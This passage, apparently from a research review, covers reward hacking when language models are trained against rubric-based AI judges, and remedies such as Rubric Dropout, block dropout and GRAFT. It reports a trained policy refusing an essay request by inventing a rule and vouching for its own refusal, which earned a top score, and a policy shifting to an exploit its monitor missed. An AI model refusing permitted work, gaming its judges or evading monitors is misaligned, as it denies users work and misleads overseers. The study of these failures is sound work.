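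Different judges can share serious errors. Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with a small judge that had learned from the written reasoning of a much larger one, gpt-oss-120b. After about 1,100 steps, the policy refused a request for a 350-word essay, citing an invented rule against writing essays and adding a note that the refusal was correct. In a published example, gpt-oss-120b gave this answer 9, the highest possible score, and the trick still worked when that judge's instructions described it. GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training, preferred the policy's answers to another model's about 90% of the time on a set of creative writing prompts.

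An ensemble of these three judges would have rewarded the trick. The three are closely related, since the small judge learned from gpt-oss-120b and OpenAI made both of the larger ones. But Zhou's panel, drawn from three model families, also accepted most of the wrong answers in the mathematical experiment described earlier. If the rubric omits something, every judge that applies it correctly gives the same undeserved score.

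### Rewarding a different selection of criteria at each step

*Rubric Dropout* changes the target during training. It argues that a fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every step, and that generic criteria such as "well-organized" reward it across many prompts. A policy can satisfy such a criterion by opening every answer with a tidy list, whatever the list contains.

The researchers first measured the problem without any remedy by training an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO on medical rubrics of about 30 criteria each, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the model on 1,000 difficult HealthBench prompts with separate rubrics written by physicians. GPT-4o-mini gave the proxy score, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much per word, gave the reference score. The reference score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the proxy score climbed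 to 72%. The gap grew from 29 to 44 points. On scientific prompts, the reference score fell further, to about 22 points below its peak by step 600. Late in training, responses were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all the scientific ones ran to the length limit.

The remedy removes a random share of the criteria from the reward at each step, always keeping at least three. The judge still marks the whole rubric in one call, so the method requires no extra judging. Tests use every criterion.

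All responses to a prompt must share the same selection of criteria, or mask, because GRPO compares them with one another. If the mask for the bicarbonate question removes the two criteria about showing the calculation, the remaining three have a total weight of 10.

| Answer | Full rubric | Advantage | Masked rubric | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: safe dose, reasons and warning | 10/18 | +0.34 | 10/10 | +1.41 |
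| B: full calculation, dangerous dose | 8/18 | −0.34 | 0/10 | −1.41 |
| C: calculation and safe dose, no reasons | 13/18 | +1.37 | 5/10 | 0 |
| D: reasons and warning, no dose | 5/18 | −1.37 | 5/10 | 0 |

On this step, training reinforces A instead of C. With a different mask, it would reinforce something else. If each answer had its own mask, B could score 8/9 on the two calculation criteria and the one about warnings, while C scored 5/10 under the mask in the table. B would then beat C, even though C meets every criterion that B meets.

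A shared mask also removes the need to decide what to divide the points by. Let c be a response's points before division, and Z any positive number that depends only on the mask, such as the total weight of the remaining criteria. The advantage is

(c/Z − average of c/Z) / (standard deviation of c/Z) = (c − average of c) / (standard deviation of c).

Z divides both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so it cancels. In the example, dividing by 18 instead of 10 would leave every advantage in the last column unchanged.

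### Why random omission might help

The researchers offer a variance argument. For each criterion k, let δₖ be the response's verdict (1 or 0) minus the group's average verdict, and let wₖ be the weight. With the full rubric, the response's lead over its group is the sum of wₖδₖ. If each criterion drops out independently with probability f, then

- the average lead is (1 − f) × the full lead
- the variance of the lead is f(1 − f) × Σ wₖ²δₖ².

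Both results follow because each criterion counts with probability 1 − f, so the variance in whether it counts is f(1 − f). On average, the mask only rescales the reward, and GRPO's standardisation removes that rescaling, so the mask's influence comes from the noise it adds.

Suppose one response leads its group by 4 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four. With 50% dropout, both have an average lead of 2. But the first response's lead is 4 half the time and 0 the other half, so its standard deviation is 2, while the second's is 1. Noisy signals slow learning, so training should move more slowly towards a trick that satisfies one criterion than towards an answer that is better all round.

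The researchers present this as intuition rather than an established mechanism, partly because it ignores how the mask changes the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. A response that leads its group only by recommending the safe dose would also get the same noisy signal as one that leads only through a trick, even though the dose criterion really matters.

### What dropout gained

The table gives the average reference score between steps 400 and 600, after the decline had set in.

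| Policy size | Medicine: none | 30% | 50% | Science: none | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout improved results by up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. With the largest policy, 50% dropout also lowered the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini credited and Claude rejected, from 40.4% to 37.2% in medicine and from 37.3% to 29.5% in science. The score on the training rubrics hardly changed. Most of the improvement came on demanding criteria. By step 600, the largest policy satisfied 44.0% of HealthBench's criteria on awareness of the patient's context with 50% dropout and 31.3% without it. Its results on communication were almost the same with and without dropout.

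The medical gains are uncertain. Nearly every setting was run only once, but the researchers ran the 4-billion-parameter medical policy with 50% dropout twice. One run averaged 26.2, which gives the 3-point gain, and the other averaged 23.1, slightly below the run without dropout. If repeated runs can differ by 3 points, none of the medical differences is convincing alone. The science results are stronger because all six settings improved, by 2.1 to 7.0 points.

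Dropout mainly affected scores after the peak. Each medical policy's best reference score was within a point of the baseline's, and the science peaks rose by at most 3.3 points. The largest science policy still fell 16.4 points from its peak with 50% dropout, compared with 21.5 without it, so about three-quarters of the decline remained. Stopping at the right time would have helped more, since the science baseline scored 67.5% at its peak, ten points above the late average with dropout. But a team needs a reference judge to know where the peak was, so dropout is most useful as protection for a team that can't tell when to stop. Its advantage persisted when the researchers extended training to two full passes through the data.

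Removing too much of the rubric cancels the benefit. In medicine, the average was at or above the baseline at dropout rates from 20% to 50%, but half a point below it at 60%. The researchers had expected dropout to fail once the remaining criteria no longer covered every aspect of quality. The exact limit is uncertain because half a point is well within the variation between runs.

### Criteria that repeat one another

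A random mask has little effect if several criteria in the rubric reward the same thing. One medical rubric in the training data concerns an elbow injury common in young children. Three of its 16 criteria, in different words, reward stating the age after which the injury becomes rare. If the program removes each criterion with a probability of 50%, the chance that it removes all three is 0.5³, or 12.5%. If it removes exactly eight of the 16, the chance is 10%. On the other steps, at least one of the three still rewards that statement.

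Block dropout groups similar criteria and removes or keeps each group as a whole, so the demand they share disappears 50% of the time. The program forms the groups before training by comparing the wording of the criteria. Repetition among criteria seems to matter a good deal, since removing half of them independently on a sample of science responses removed only about 20% of the variation in reward.

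With 50% dropout, the block version scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than independent masks in all six combinations of field and policy size. The largest gain again comes from the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, and it depends on which runs you compare. Block dropout scored 25.9 against 23.1 for independent masks in the later pair of runs, but 25.1 against 26.2 in the earlier pair.

POW3R, another 2026 method, does nearly the opposite of dropout by giving more weight to the criteria that best separate the responses in a group, which should make the training signal more informative. In the medical test by *Rubric Dropout*, it did worse than no remedy, with a late average of 27.0 compared with 28.2. GPT-4o-mini also wrongly credited more criteria, 42.2% compared with 40.4%. The researchers suggest that when a policy is just learning to exploit a criterion, some responses pass it and others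 fail, so POW3R increases the reward for exploiting it. They ran only one test, using a simplified version that didn't smooth the weights over time, so this is weak evidence against POW3R itself. But *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also found no benefit from a reweighted medical rubric, which left appropriateness at 25.3 compared with 26.0.

### Qualities the rubric never mentions

None of these methods can identify what a rubric has left out. If a rubric has no criterion for conciseness, neither does any random selection of its criteria, so dropout never rewards conciseness directly. The tests of dropout don't show whether it helps indirectly, because the reference judge also used rubrics and nobody compared the answers without a rubric.

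Methods that keep the policy close to its starting point can preserve a quality that the rubric doesn't list. If the untrained model writes concisely, a policy that stays near it probably will too. But these methods preserve the untrained model's bad habits as much as its good ones, and they can't add a quality it lacks. This is why the penalty in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* restored appropriateness only by removing the gains in coverage.

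A monitor can supply a missing criterion. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, describes GRAFT, a method in which responses flagged by a monitor can change only a set of extra parameters, which the developers delete after training. In an arithmetic task where the monitor recognised one of three exploits, penalising flagged responses led the policy to use an undetected exploit in about 26% of its answers, whereas GRAFT reduced all exploits to nearly zero. The monitor still has to recognise some form of the fault, so a team using GRAFT to prevent padding would first have to notice and describe it.

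*RubricArmor* (2026), the attack-and-repair method described earlier, similarly argues that remedies applied during training leave the rubric's defects in place. It therefore treats rubric repair as an addition to these remedies rather than a replacement. Dropout or a KL penalty may delay serious damage from a judge's errors, but if the rubric has no criterion for a safe dose, someone still has to add one.
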